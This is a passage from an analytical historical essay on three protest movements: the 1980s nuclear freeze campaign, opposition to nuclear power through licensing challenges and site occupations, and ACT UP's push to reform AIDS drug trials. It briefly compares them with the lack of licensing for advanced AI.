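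On 5 August the full House replaced the freeze with a resolution that supported Reagan's arms talks. The new text kept the word "freezes" but applied it to forces at "equal and substantially reduced levels", so the reductions would have to come first. Activists called this sort of proposal a "phony freeze". The replacement won by 204 votes to 202. In a diary entry published by the Reagan Foundation, Reagan credited his phone calls for the win.

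The November elections brought the freeze 26 more votes in the House, which passed a resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149. The debate had taken 42 hours over six days, according to Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*. By then its opponents had won several concessions. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, part of a database of congressional votes, includes these terms:

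- American and Soviet negotiators would decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze.
- The United States could go on modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement.
- Even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type.

NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that a late amendment would also end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution was not binding, and Reagan still refused to support it.

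Twenty days later the House approved money for the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. The House has 435 seats, so at least 82 members must have voted for both the freeze and the missile. The two votes did not even contradict each other, because the resolution allowed new weapons until a treaty took effect. Voteview gives these counts for the main votes:

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
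|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replace the freeze with support for Reagan's arms talks | Passed, 204–202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Freeze resolution | Passed, 278–149 |
| 24 May 1983 | House | Release money for the MX | Passed, 239–186 |
| 25 May 1983 | Senate | Release money for the MX | Passed, 59–39 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed, 58–40 |
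| 1 November 1983 | House | Remove $2.2 billion for the MX | Failed, 208–217 |
| 5 October 1984 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed, 55–42 |

The movement may have had more effect on the MX missile than on the freeze itself, because Congress controlled the money for the MX but only the president could negotiate a freeze. In December 1982, a month after the referendums, Congress refused to pay for the first five missiles until the administration found an adequate way to base them. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the freeze movement and reports that no modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon before. But the basing plans had real problems, which gave members another reason to vote no. In November 1983 the MX survived in the House by only nine votes, and Cortright reports that the programme eventually shrank from 200 missiles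 to 50.

### The White House response

Officials seldom admit that protesters influenced them, so memoirs and interviews are weak evidence either way. Maar instead used internal White House memos, which leave little doubt that Reagan's staff took the movement seriously. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another official, Red Cavaney, warned on 16 April that it would be very hard to neutralise the movement completely. He advised against mocking its supporters and proposed working through the media and friendly think tanks. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would have to adopt "freeze language" to co-opt any significant part of the movement.

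Reagan's language did change. In a radio address on 17 April, published by the Reagan Library, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement he repeated often in later years. To those who protested against nuclear war, he said, "I'm with you." The timing and the memos make it likely that the movement influenced what Reagan said. They are much weaker evidence that it changed his intentions, since Cicconi recommended conciliatory language as a way to win "the propaganda battle".

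The administration also fought the freeze openly. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, told Wittner that he had led a group from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies whose members travelled the country to speak against it. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. A declassified FBI report contradicted him the following March.

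On 23 March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles before they reached the United States. The plan let him promise an escape from nuclear weapons without halting their production. Some of his allies had wanted such a plan partly for this reason. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him in July 1982 that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Reagan may have shared this motive, but his own dislike of nuclear weapons would also explain the plan's appeal to him.

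Maar suggests that the freeze movement may never have recovered from SDI. Yet the House passed its freeze resolution six weeks after Reagan announced SDI, and other events also hurt the movement. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which deepened Americans' distrust of the Soviets, and the media lost interest in the campaign after that year.

The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a defining issue. Freeze Voter '84, the freeze campaign's electoral arm, failed to stop Reagan's re-election. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE to form what became Peace Action.

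### Why the movement faded

Meyer argues that institutions absorb protest. People join mass movements when they lose faith in the officials and experts who normally handle a problem. If those officials seem to be coping again, marching becomes less urgent, even if the problem remains. Reagan's softer language and his arms proposals therefore made it harder to mobilise people, even as military spending rose and NATO put new missiles in Europe. A simple demand like "freeze" is vulnerable to this because officials can adopt its words and change the details, and a crowd can't easily supervise the drafting of something like a verification clause.

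Some critics on the left blame the campaign itself. Howard Lisnoff, a former freeze canvasser, writes in CounterPunch that it "made no demands on power". He recalls a worker at a nuclear submarine factory who happily signed the petition because signing required no effort. The campaign did make a demand, since a real freeze would have halted weapons programmes in both countries. Lisnoff's criticism is fairer when applied to the campaign's leverage, because a member of Congress could vote for the freeze, vote for the MX missile three weeks later, and expect little punishment.

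Martin makes a related argument that the freeze was easier to co-opt because it had no militant wing to push politicians into concessions to the moderates. Militant activists did block weapons laboratories and submarine bases in these years, but the freeze leadership kept its distance from them, according to Waging Nonviolence. More disruption might have made the movement harder to ignore, or it might have alienated the bishops, town meetings and Republican voters who supported it. The history of the freeze doesn't show which, because the campaign never tried disruption.

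### Who deserves credit for the INF Treaty

In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Wittner counts this among the movement's victories. In autumn 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose to the Soviet leader at the time that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. He seems to have been thinking about public pressure. Wittner also argues that the movement influenced Gorbachev, who met Western peace leaders and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations.

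Reagan, however, proposed the terms of the treaty before the freeze campaign succeeded nationally. In November 1981 he offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own, an offer later known as the zero option. Most observers saw it as a way to stall negotiations. The pressure behind it came largely from Europe. Reagan recalled that his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted talks partly because of public feeling in West Germany, according to the History News Network. American marchers in 1982 therefore can't have caused the offer, but they might have made it harder for Reagan to back out once Gorbachev was willing to accept it.

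Supporters of the build-up have a different explanation, that the Soviet Union couldn't keep up with American military spending. George Bush said this in remarks quoted by ZNetwork, and added that the Cold War would have continued if the country had listened to the "freezers". Military spending may have weakened the Soviet economy, but there is some evidence that SDI didn't force the Soviets into a ruinous race. Roald Sagdeev, then head of the Soviet space research institute, led studies that advised against copying SDI and recommended much cheaper countermeasures.

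Other historians emphasise Reagan's personal hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar replies that Reagan left the details of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control, so his convictions alone can't explain the change. Gorbachev's role is hard to dispute, since the treaty needed a Soviet leader who would accept it. But he took office in March 1985, almost three years after Reagan began to soften his language, so he can't explain that shift.

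In his 2017 book *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War*, William Knoblauch rejects both the claim that the protests forced Reagan into arms control and the claim that they failed because activists missed their goals, according to a 2018 review in *Essays in History*. This middle position fits the evidence best. The movement probably made it politically harder for Reagan to oppose arms control, but the treaty also depended on European politics and on Gorbachev.

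### The scientists' channel to Moscow

As the mass movement faded, a small group of scientists built a direct channel to the Soviet leadership. The account of this work comes from three participants, so it may overstate the group's importance, but it describes in detail how insiders turned a general demand into something governments could check.

After the SDI speech, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, organised a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defences. Frank von Hippel, who chaired FAS, and its director, Jeremy Stone, replied that they did, and the two groups began to visit each other. In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. When Gorbachev took power, Velikhov became a close adviser, which gave the American scientists a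 route to the top of the Soviet government.

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan was not interested. A lasting ban also required each side to be sure that the other was not testing underground, a problem that had limited the 1963 treaty. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy run seismic stations together around both countries' test sites. Velikhov obtained his government's approval over a weekend.

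American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began to set up three stations. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, which made it easier to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Two years later Soviet seismologists came to Nevada. A private group had shown that the Soviet Union would admit foreign inspectors, which American opponents of a test ban had long doubted.

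The scientists used the same method on other problems. American negotiators had argued that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles on ships from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. In July 1989 Velikhov borrowed a Soviet cruiser for a day, and a detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a warhead up to 70 metres away. At a workshop in 1991 the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet official that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from old warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads.

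The seismic project had its clearest political effect in Congress. Markey, who had sponsored the House freeze resolution, worked on a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. It passed the House in August 1986, a month after the seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan. The Senate took six more years to agree. In October 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed a testing moratorium and required the government to open talks on a full ban. Countries concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It is still not in force, but von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

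Outsiders also worked for the 1992 law. Some freeze campaigners who wanted more confrontation had founded American Peace Test, which organised civil disobedience at the Nevada test site. Cortright credits the campaign it started with persuading Congress. The two accounts are compatible, because protest could give members of Congress a reason to act while the seismic stations weakened the argument that the Soviets would cheat. The demand to stop testing was also narrower than the freeze, and Congress could enforce it by refusing to pay for tests.

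## Licensing challenges and site occupations against nuclear power

An American utility needed a federal permit to build a nuclear reactor and a federal licence to run it, and the law let outsiders contest both. The freeze campaign had no such legal route, and US developers of advanced AI face no such licensing requirement. In the 1970s some opponents of nuclear power fought reactors in hearings and courts, while others occupied the building sites. Neither method stopped many reactors outright, but both could contribute to delays, which made reactors more expensive.

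### How a reactor got its licence

Public hearings on reactors grew out of a dispute between officials. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was considering an experimental reactor near Detroit and Toledo. Its expert advisers concluded that they had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC refused to show their report to the governor of Michigan and issued a construction permit anyway. This angered members of Congress, according to the official history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. Senator Clinton Anderson attached new rules to a bill the industry badly wanted, which insured reactor owners against the cost of an accident. From 1957 the AEC had to publish its advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application.

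By the early 1970s an application went through four steps:

1. The utility applied for a construction permit. AEC staff and the expert advisers reviewed the design, which was not yet complete.
2. A licensing board held a public hearing. Neighbours, environmental groups and state governments could ask to join as intervenors, outside parties with the right to present evidence and question witnesses.
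3. The utility built the plant and applied for an operating licence, this time with a detailed design. Opponents could ask for a second hearing.
4. A party that lost could appeal within the AEC and then to a federal court.

Opponents had the most leverage at the second hearing, because by then the utility had spent most of the money and could not earn any back until it had the licence.

Intervenors were only one cause of delay. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50%. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Utilities were also ordering much larger reactors than anyone had run before, which raised new safety questions.

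The threat of delay alone sometimes led utilities to change a plant's design. In the late 1960s environmentalists objected that nuclear plants released warm water that could harm fish. Utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers or ponds, but according to the NRC history, they came to find lawsuits, postponements and bad publicity more costly. By 1971 most nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waterways included cooling systems.

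### Calvert Cliffs and the core-cooling hearings

A law that took effect in January 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental impact of their actions. The AEC interpreted it narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if someone at the hearing raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act".

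The ruling required the AEC to do its own review of every reactor's environmental impact. James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman that summer, chose not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". The ruling didn't stop Calvert Cliffs, which began operating in 1975.

The AEC also faced doubts about reactor safety. If a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, an emergency system was supposed to flood the core before it melted. In late 1970 and early 1971, government researchers in Idaho tested this on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not show that real systems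 would fail. But nobody had predicted it, which cast doubt on the calculations behind those systems.

The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and hurriedly issued interim safety rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, attacked the rules as vague. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's reservations. The AEC decided to hold one national hearing to avoid repeating the argument at every plant's hearing.

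This decision gave the critics a much more prominent forum. Ford and Kendall (1974), themselves leading critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups for which the Union provided technical expertise. The hearing began in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Testimony revealed that the AEC's experts disagreed about the value of the interim rules, and the dispute made front-page news.

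The NRC history describes the final rule's revisions as small but important. The damage to the AEC's credibility was probably more significant. A government reactor scientist who called a reactor unsafe was harder to dismiss than an activist who did. The critics needed people inside the laboratories who had doubts, and those people needed a setting where someone would question them about those doubts.

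Inside experts could also be persuasive when most colleagues disagreed with them. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that radiation at the permitted level would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most radiation specialists sided with the AEC, which replied that such exposure was impossible. The AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public.

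In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics had long argued that one agency should not both promote and regulate the same industry. They were not solely responsible for the split, however, because President Nixon had asked for a reorganisation, hoping to license reactors faster.

### How delay became cost

A utility borrows to build a reactor and accrues interest for years before it can sell any electricity. Suppose it has borrowed $2 billion at 12% annual interest for a plant that is ready to run. If a dispute holds up the licence for three years, the debt grows to $2 billion × 1.12³, or about $2.81 billion. The delay alone raises the plant's cost by 40%.

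Delay cost a utility most when interest rates were high and it had already spent heavily on the plant. In the example, lowering the interest rate from 12% to 6% would reduce the added cost of the three-year delay from $810 million to about $380 million. If the dispute came before construction, when the utility had spent only $50 million, the delay would add about $20 million even at 12%.

Lawsuits also raised costs indirectly. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, describes how German officials tried to make construction permits "court-proof" by answering every possible objection in advance, which slowed each permit. Stricter standards required more materials, labour and engineering. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that, without delays from court orders and changes in safety requirements, German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead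 of 14.7. The estimate combines the two causes, and some of the new requirements would have come without any lawsuits.

Opponents seldom won their cases in the end. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's construction permit or operating licence. In a later exception, German courts invalidated the permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor after it had run only briefly.

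### Wyhl, Seabrook and Diablo Canyon

In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, soon after work began. Police removed them, but within days several thousand returned. They stayed for most of the year, until the state government and the contractor agreed to a moratorium, and the reactor was never built.

A court also helped the occupiers at Wyhl. The licensing authority had ordered work to continue despite a lawsuit, arguing that the region would otherwise run short of electricity. In March 1975 judges in Freiburg rejected this argument and withdrew the order. The occupation and the lawsuit put pressure on the state government at the same time, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone. The early timing also helped, because the utility had little to lose by stopping.

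American activists copied the tactic at Seabrook, New Hampshire. About 2,000 members and supporters of the Clamshell Alliance occupied the site on 30 April 1977, and the next day police arrested 1,414 of them. Many refused bail and spent up to two weeks in National Guard armouries, which brought national news coverage. Construction continued, but the owners eventually cancelled the second of the two planned reactors, and the first did not open until 1990.

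An elected official, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, caused much of Seabrook's later delay. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a reactor, and Seabrook's zone extended into Massachusetts. Dukakis refused to take part in the planning, arguing that nobody could evacuate the crowded beaches in time. In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule that let it assess a plan written by the utility instead and assume that state officials would help in a real emergency. It then licensed the plant.

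The same refusal succeeded at Shoreham, on Long Island, where protesters had also been active. Governor Mario Cuomo would not cooperate on evacuation, and although the NRC granted a low-power licence, the utility agreed not to operate the finished plant in return for concessions from the state. Governors could use this tactic from inside government, but they had a reason to do so only because many voters had come to fear the plants.

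A two-week blockade in September 1981 made the Diablo Canyon plant in California famous, and police made about 1,900 arrests. As the blockade was ending, an engineer at the utility discovered that the company had used the wrong diagrams for some of the plant's earthquake supports. That discovery, rather than the blockade, directly led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to suspend the plant's licence that November. The two reactors entered service in 1985 and 1986.

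Some activists took part in both licensing challenges and site occupations. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that opponents of Diablo Canyon and Seabrook had to learn enough engineering and regulatory law to identify each plant's faults. That knowledge helped in licensing hearings and made it harder for officials to dismiss the protesters at the plant gates.

### Why the same movement did better in some countries

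Kitschelt compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and attributed their different tactics and results to the structure of each state. A state is open if outsiders can get their demands into policymaking, for example through several competitive parties or a legislature that acts independently of the government. It has strong capacity if it can carry out the policies it chooses, which is easier with centralised administration and weak courts.

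| | Strong capacity to carry out policy | Weak capacity to carry out policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to demands** | Sweden: opponents work through parties and a referendum, and policy changes | United States: opponents use hearings and lawsuits, and policy stalls |
| **Closed to demands** | France: opponents turn to confrontation, and policy hardly changes | West Germany: opponents turn to confrontation and lawsuits, and policy stalls |

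The theory explains the choice of tactics separately from their success. An open political system encourages people to use official channels, and a closed one pushes them to protest outside those channels. But even a closed state may be unable to carry out its programme, so West German opponents could obstruct a policy they could not rewrite. Kitschelt points out that earlier student movements had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden or the United States. The occupation of Seabrook fits the theory less well, since many Americans chose confrontation even though they had official channels.

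Hilson argues in *Critiquing Kitschelt* that the comparison gets the number of French lawsuits wrong, and that this error invalidates the whole framework. Kolb's figures support the first objection. French opponents sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and filed about as many cases per reactor as the Germans did. French courts dismissed most of the cases because France had no atomic energy law with safety standards that judges could enforce. These findings are a serious problem for Kitschelt's account of why activists choose their tactics, but less of one for the claim that a strong, closed state can ignore activists.

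Four countries are also too few to test a theory with this many variables. Kolb examined 18 industrial democracies up to 1986 and calculated what share of each country's planned reactors opponents might have prevented. Success was most strongly associated with disagreement among political leaders, and had no significant association with the size of the movement on its own. Openness mattered only after Kolb excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents were trying to prevent a first reactor, which is easier than halting an established programme. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* gives a similar reason, that governments without a national nuclear industry found it easier to abandon nuclear power.

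Kolb's measure probably overstates what the movements achieved. It compares reactors built with reactors planned, and many governments had planned for growth in electricity use that never came. The result about divided leaders is more convincing because it also appears in the history of individual countries.

France and West Germany had violent clashes at reactor sites. In November 1976 about 10,000 people demonstrated at Brokdorf in northern Germany, and some broke through police barriers. The battle that followed put nuclear power on the national agenda, and regional branches of the two governing parties began to oppose it. A court that suspended work at Brokdorf asked how it was supposed to identify the public interest when politicians disagreed. West Germany issued no construction licences for reactors between July 1977 and July 1982.

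In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on a reactor site at Malville, in south-eastern France, and fought the police. France's main parties stayed broadly in favour of nuclear power, the movement lost credibility, and the government carried on building. The French crowd was larger than the German one, so size can't explain the different outcomes. Violence was risky in both countries, but Germany had politicians ready to take up the protesters' demand.

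### Why American orders stopped

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the problem and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area. In polls cited by The Wilson Quarterly's *atomic energy 1945 1985*, supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents by 53% to 29% just before the accident, but afterwards opponents were in the majority for the first time.

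The decline in American reactor building began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident doesn't explain it. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that orders peaked at 41 in 1973 and had fallen to two in 1978. Koomey writes in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

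The Wilson Quarterly counts 40 cancelled reactor orders in the four years before the Three Mile Island accident and another 61 between the accident and about 1985. The rate was roughly ten a year in both periods, so the accident did not obviously speed up cancellations. It may have prevented a recovery, however, and the evacuation rule adopted after it gave governors a way to block the Shoreham plant. The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences for a time, but it granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after it resumed.

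These dates show that the accident did not start the decline, but they don't show how much of it was due to the movement and how much to the economy. Lawsuits, stricter rules, inflation and weaker demand all came before 1979. Utilities had ordered reactors when electricity use was doubling every ten years or less. After the oil crisis of 1973 it grew much more slowly, and plants that had looked necessary no longer did. Borrowing then became extremely expensive, and in 1980 the interest rate that American banks charged their safest customers passed 20%.

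The industry also made mistakes. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, blames government subsidies for encouraging too many designs and a rush to larger plants. Manufacturers had won early orders by guaranteeing the price, but they abandoned the guarantees after heavy losses, and later overruns fell on utilities and their customers. AIER also blames "activist regulation" for delays and overruns. Activists had pressed for many of the rules, so if AIER is right, the movement had some effect.

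Time reports that the average time to build a nuclear plant rose from about seven years in 1970 to twelve, and attributes this to safety and environmental concerns. The longer a plant took, the more interest the utility paid and the more time it had to notice that demand had fallen short of the forecast. The shortfall would probably have led utilities to cancel many orders even without a movement. The movement most plausibly contributed by causing expensive delays when utilities already had reasons to cancel.

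Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that anti-nuclear protest surged after an American reactor was cancelled, as activists gained confidence and stayed mobilised. The nuclear freeze movement, by contrast, faded when officials appeared to be dealing with the problem.

### The price of success in Germany

The AEC argued around 1970 that reactors did less environmental harm than coal plants. Many opponents were not persuaded at the time, but the argument became stronger as scientists learned more about air pollution and climate change. Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best-studied case. The German Green party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered the national government in 1998, and that government agreed with utilities to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, reversed itself after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and closed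 eight reactors that year. The last three shut in April 2023.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, estimated the cost of the closures after Fukushima. It used hourly data to model how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The 2019 version put the cost at about $12 billion a year, most of it from 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. The 2022 version lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Even the largest estimates of the savings from avoided accidents and nuclear waste were far smaller.

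Defenders of the phase-out point out that German coal power fell over the following decade while wind and solar grew, but coal use could have fallen faster with the reactors still running. A better reply is that the phase-out helped create political support for renewable energy, so Germany might have built fewer wind turbines if it had kept its reactors. The economists' model holds investment in renewables fixed, so it can't test this idea. Critics can also object that an average accident cost is a poor measure of a rare disaster that makes a region uninhabitable.

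The protesters of the 1970s are also not solely to blame, since Merkel's extension of reactor lifetimes might have survived without Fukushima. But the movement built the party and the public hostility that made a rapid exit possible, so if it takes some of the credit for the closures, it also bears some of the responsibility for the deaths.

Several governments have since turned back towards nuclear power. California's legislature voted in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon open past its planned closure in 2025. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and in January 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's exit a serious strategic mistake. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders intended to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. One of them requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, which would leave intervenors much less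 time to delay a reactor.

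## Protest that wins a seat with the regulator: ACT UP and AIDS drugs

In 1987 people with AIDS wanted regulators to move faster, but they had no formal say in how researchers tested drugs. Opponents of nuclear reactors, who wanted regulators to slow down, had a legal right to question the government's experts. Within about four years, people with AIDS had seats on the federal committees that planned AIDS drug trials. Much of the credit belongs to ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, whose members picketed health officials and negotiated with them during the same period.

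### What patients objected to

A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress shifted the agency's emphasis towards formal proof that a drug worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe. By the 1980s the FDA usually asked for three phases of trials:

1. Phase I was a small trial to find a suitable dose and check for toxic effects.
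2. Phase II was a larger and longer trial to test whether the drug worked.
3. Phase III was larger still and compared the drug with other treatments.

Testing and approving a drug usually took six to eight years, according to *Impure Science*, Epstein's (1996) history of the disputes over AIDS research. Few people diagnosed with AIDS in 1987 could expect to live that long.

The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, much faster. In its Phase II trial, 145 patients took AZT and 137 took a placebo. By September 1986, 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT, and researchers ended the trial early. Approval came in March 1987, without a Phase III trial.

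The trial also showed patients what they disliked about the system. Researchers could prove that AZT worked only if enough people in the placebo group died or fell ill. To keep the results clear, they barred participants from taking other medicines. Later trials had similar rules, and some family doctors were astonished to learn that their patients were not allowed to take a drug to prevent pneumonia, the most common cause of death. Strict entry rules kept other people out. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found only three eligible.

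Some patients in the AZT trial broke the rules by pooling their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug. Others opened the capsules and tasted them to find out which they had been given, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. Researchers said that blood tests revealed little cheating, but they could not run a trial unless patients joined it and broadly followed the instructions. That dependence gave people with AIDS a kind of leverage that few protesters have over a regulator.

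### Learning the science

ACT UP began in New York in early 1987. Its Treatment and Data Committee set out to understand drug research well enough to argue with the people who ran it. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, taught new members, but most of the committee's leading figures had no scientific training. Mark Harrington was writing scripts for a film company when he joined. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members.

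Patients and their doctors also ran their own trials. In May 1987 activists asked Anthony Fauci, who headed the federal institute responsible for AIDS drug trials, to recommend inhaled pentamidine for preventing pneumonia. Fauci refused because nobody had shown that it worked. Community groups in New York and San Francisco then tested it, while Fauci's institute took more than a year to start recruiting for its own trial. In 1989 the FDA approved the treatment, its first approval based entirely on data from community-based research.

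Epstein gives several reasons why scientists began to listen. Once activists could discuss a trial in technical language, researchers felt bound by their own professional standards to answer their arguments. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist with a Mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, found that researchers expected little of her until she spoke. Activists also had practical knowledge that researchers lacked about which trials patients would join and which rules they would break.

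Statisticians had argued for years that researchers excluded too many patients from trials, and this disagreement among professionals helped ACT UP. At a conference in Montreal in June 1989, the group handed out a detailed plan for AIDS research. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, was almost afraid to approach the men distributing it, but she found many of their proposals sensible and later invited activists to her working group. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles, one by leading statisticians and the other by an AIDS researcher, that endorsed broader entry rules and closer cooperation with patients. Many of these practices were already standard in cancer research, and the activists got AIDS researchers to adopt them.

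The activists also changed their minds about placebo trials. In 1988 ACT UP wanted the FDA to declare them unethical. By 1991 Jim Eigo, one of the committee's main writers, accepted that a short placebo trial was sometimes the best way to answer an important question.

### The FDA protest

On 11 October 1988, protesters from around the country gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the crowd at about 1,500. Some lay on the ground with mock tombstones, one reading "I got the placebo". Police arrested 176 people, according to the Wojnarowicz Foundation.

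The organisers prepared a handbook on drug approval so that ordinary picketers could explain the group's complaints and proposals. They also briefed reporters in advance. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) quotes the organisers' summary of the demand: "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker." That summary made the protest sound more moderate than it was, since ACT UP also wanted patients to have access to drugs that had passed only Phase I.

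Two weeks later, activists met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in the group, told Epstein that they had now shown their "firepower out on the street". At the meeting, they focused on about five issues instead of all forty of their demands. Officials took the meeting seriously because of the protest, and the activists had prepared specific requests.

Demonstrations also brought in recruits. The negotiators on the Treatment and Data Committee, a small group of well-read amateurs, depended on these recruits for support. Deborah Gould, a sociologist and former member of ACT UP's Chicago chapter, argues in *Moving Politics* (2009) that the movement grew as lesbians and gay men turned their grief into anger.

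However, the FDA had started to make concessions before the protest. In July 1988 its commissioner, Frank Young, announced that patients could import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. Couriers were already smuggling in such drugs, and "buyers clubs" were selling them in major cities. The agency also introduced a fast-track programme that year. *Special FDA designations for drug development* explains that a company whose drug had passed Phase I could work with the FDA to design a Phase II trial that might be enough for approval. The agency announced the programme within two weeks of the protest, so it must have been working on it already.

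### Parallel track and seats on the committees

ACT UP next targeted Fauci's institute, which decided which drugs to test and how. Eigo and other New York members proposed a "parallel track" that would give people who couldn't join a trial the experimental drug for free while the trial went on.

Many officials thought this would ruin research, because nobody would risk getting a placebo if they could get the drug elsewhere. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied that the existing rules were already ruining it. People who joined a trial only to get a drug cheated or dropped out, which made the data unreliable. If those people could get the drug another way, the remaining volunteers would be more likely to follow the trial's rules.

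Fauci came round to this view in June 1989, after meetings with activists including Larry Kramer, who had called him "an incompetent idiot" in print. He said it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get patients into trials. In a much later interview, *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he said the old approach was ill-suited to HIV "and the activists knew it". Under the new policy, however, patients eligible for a trial could not choose the parallel track instead, according to *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*.

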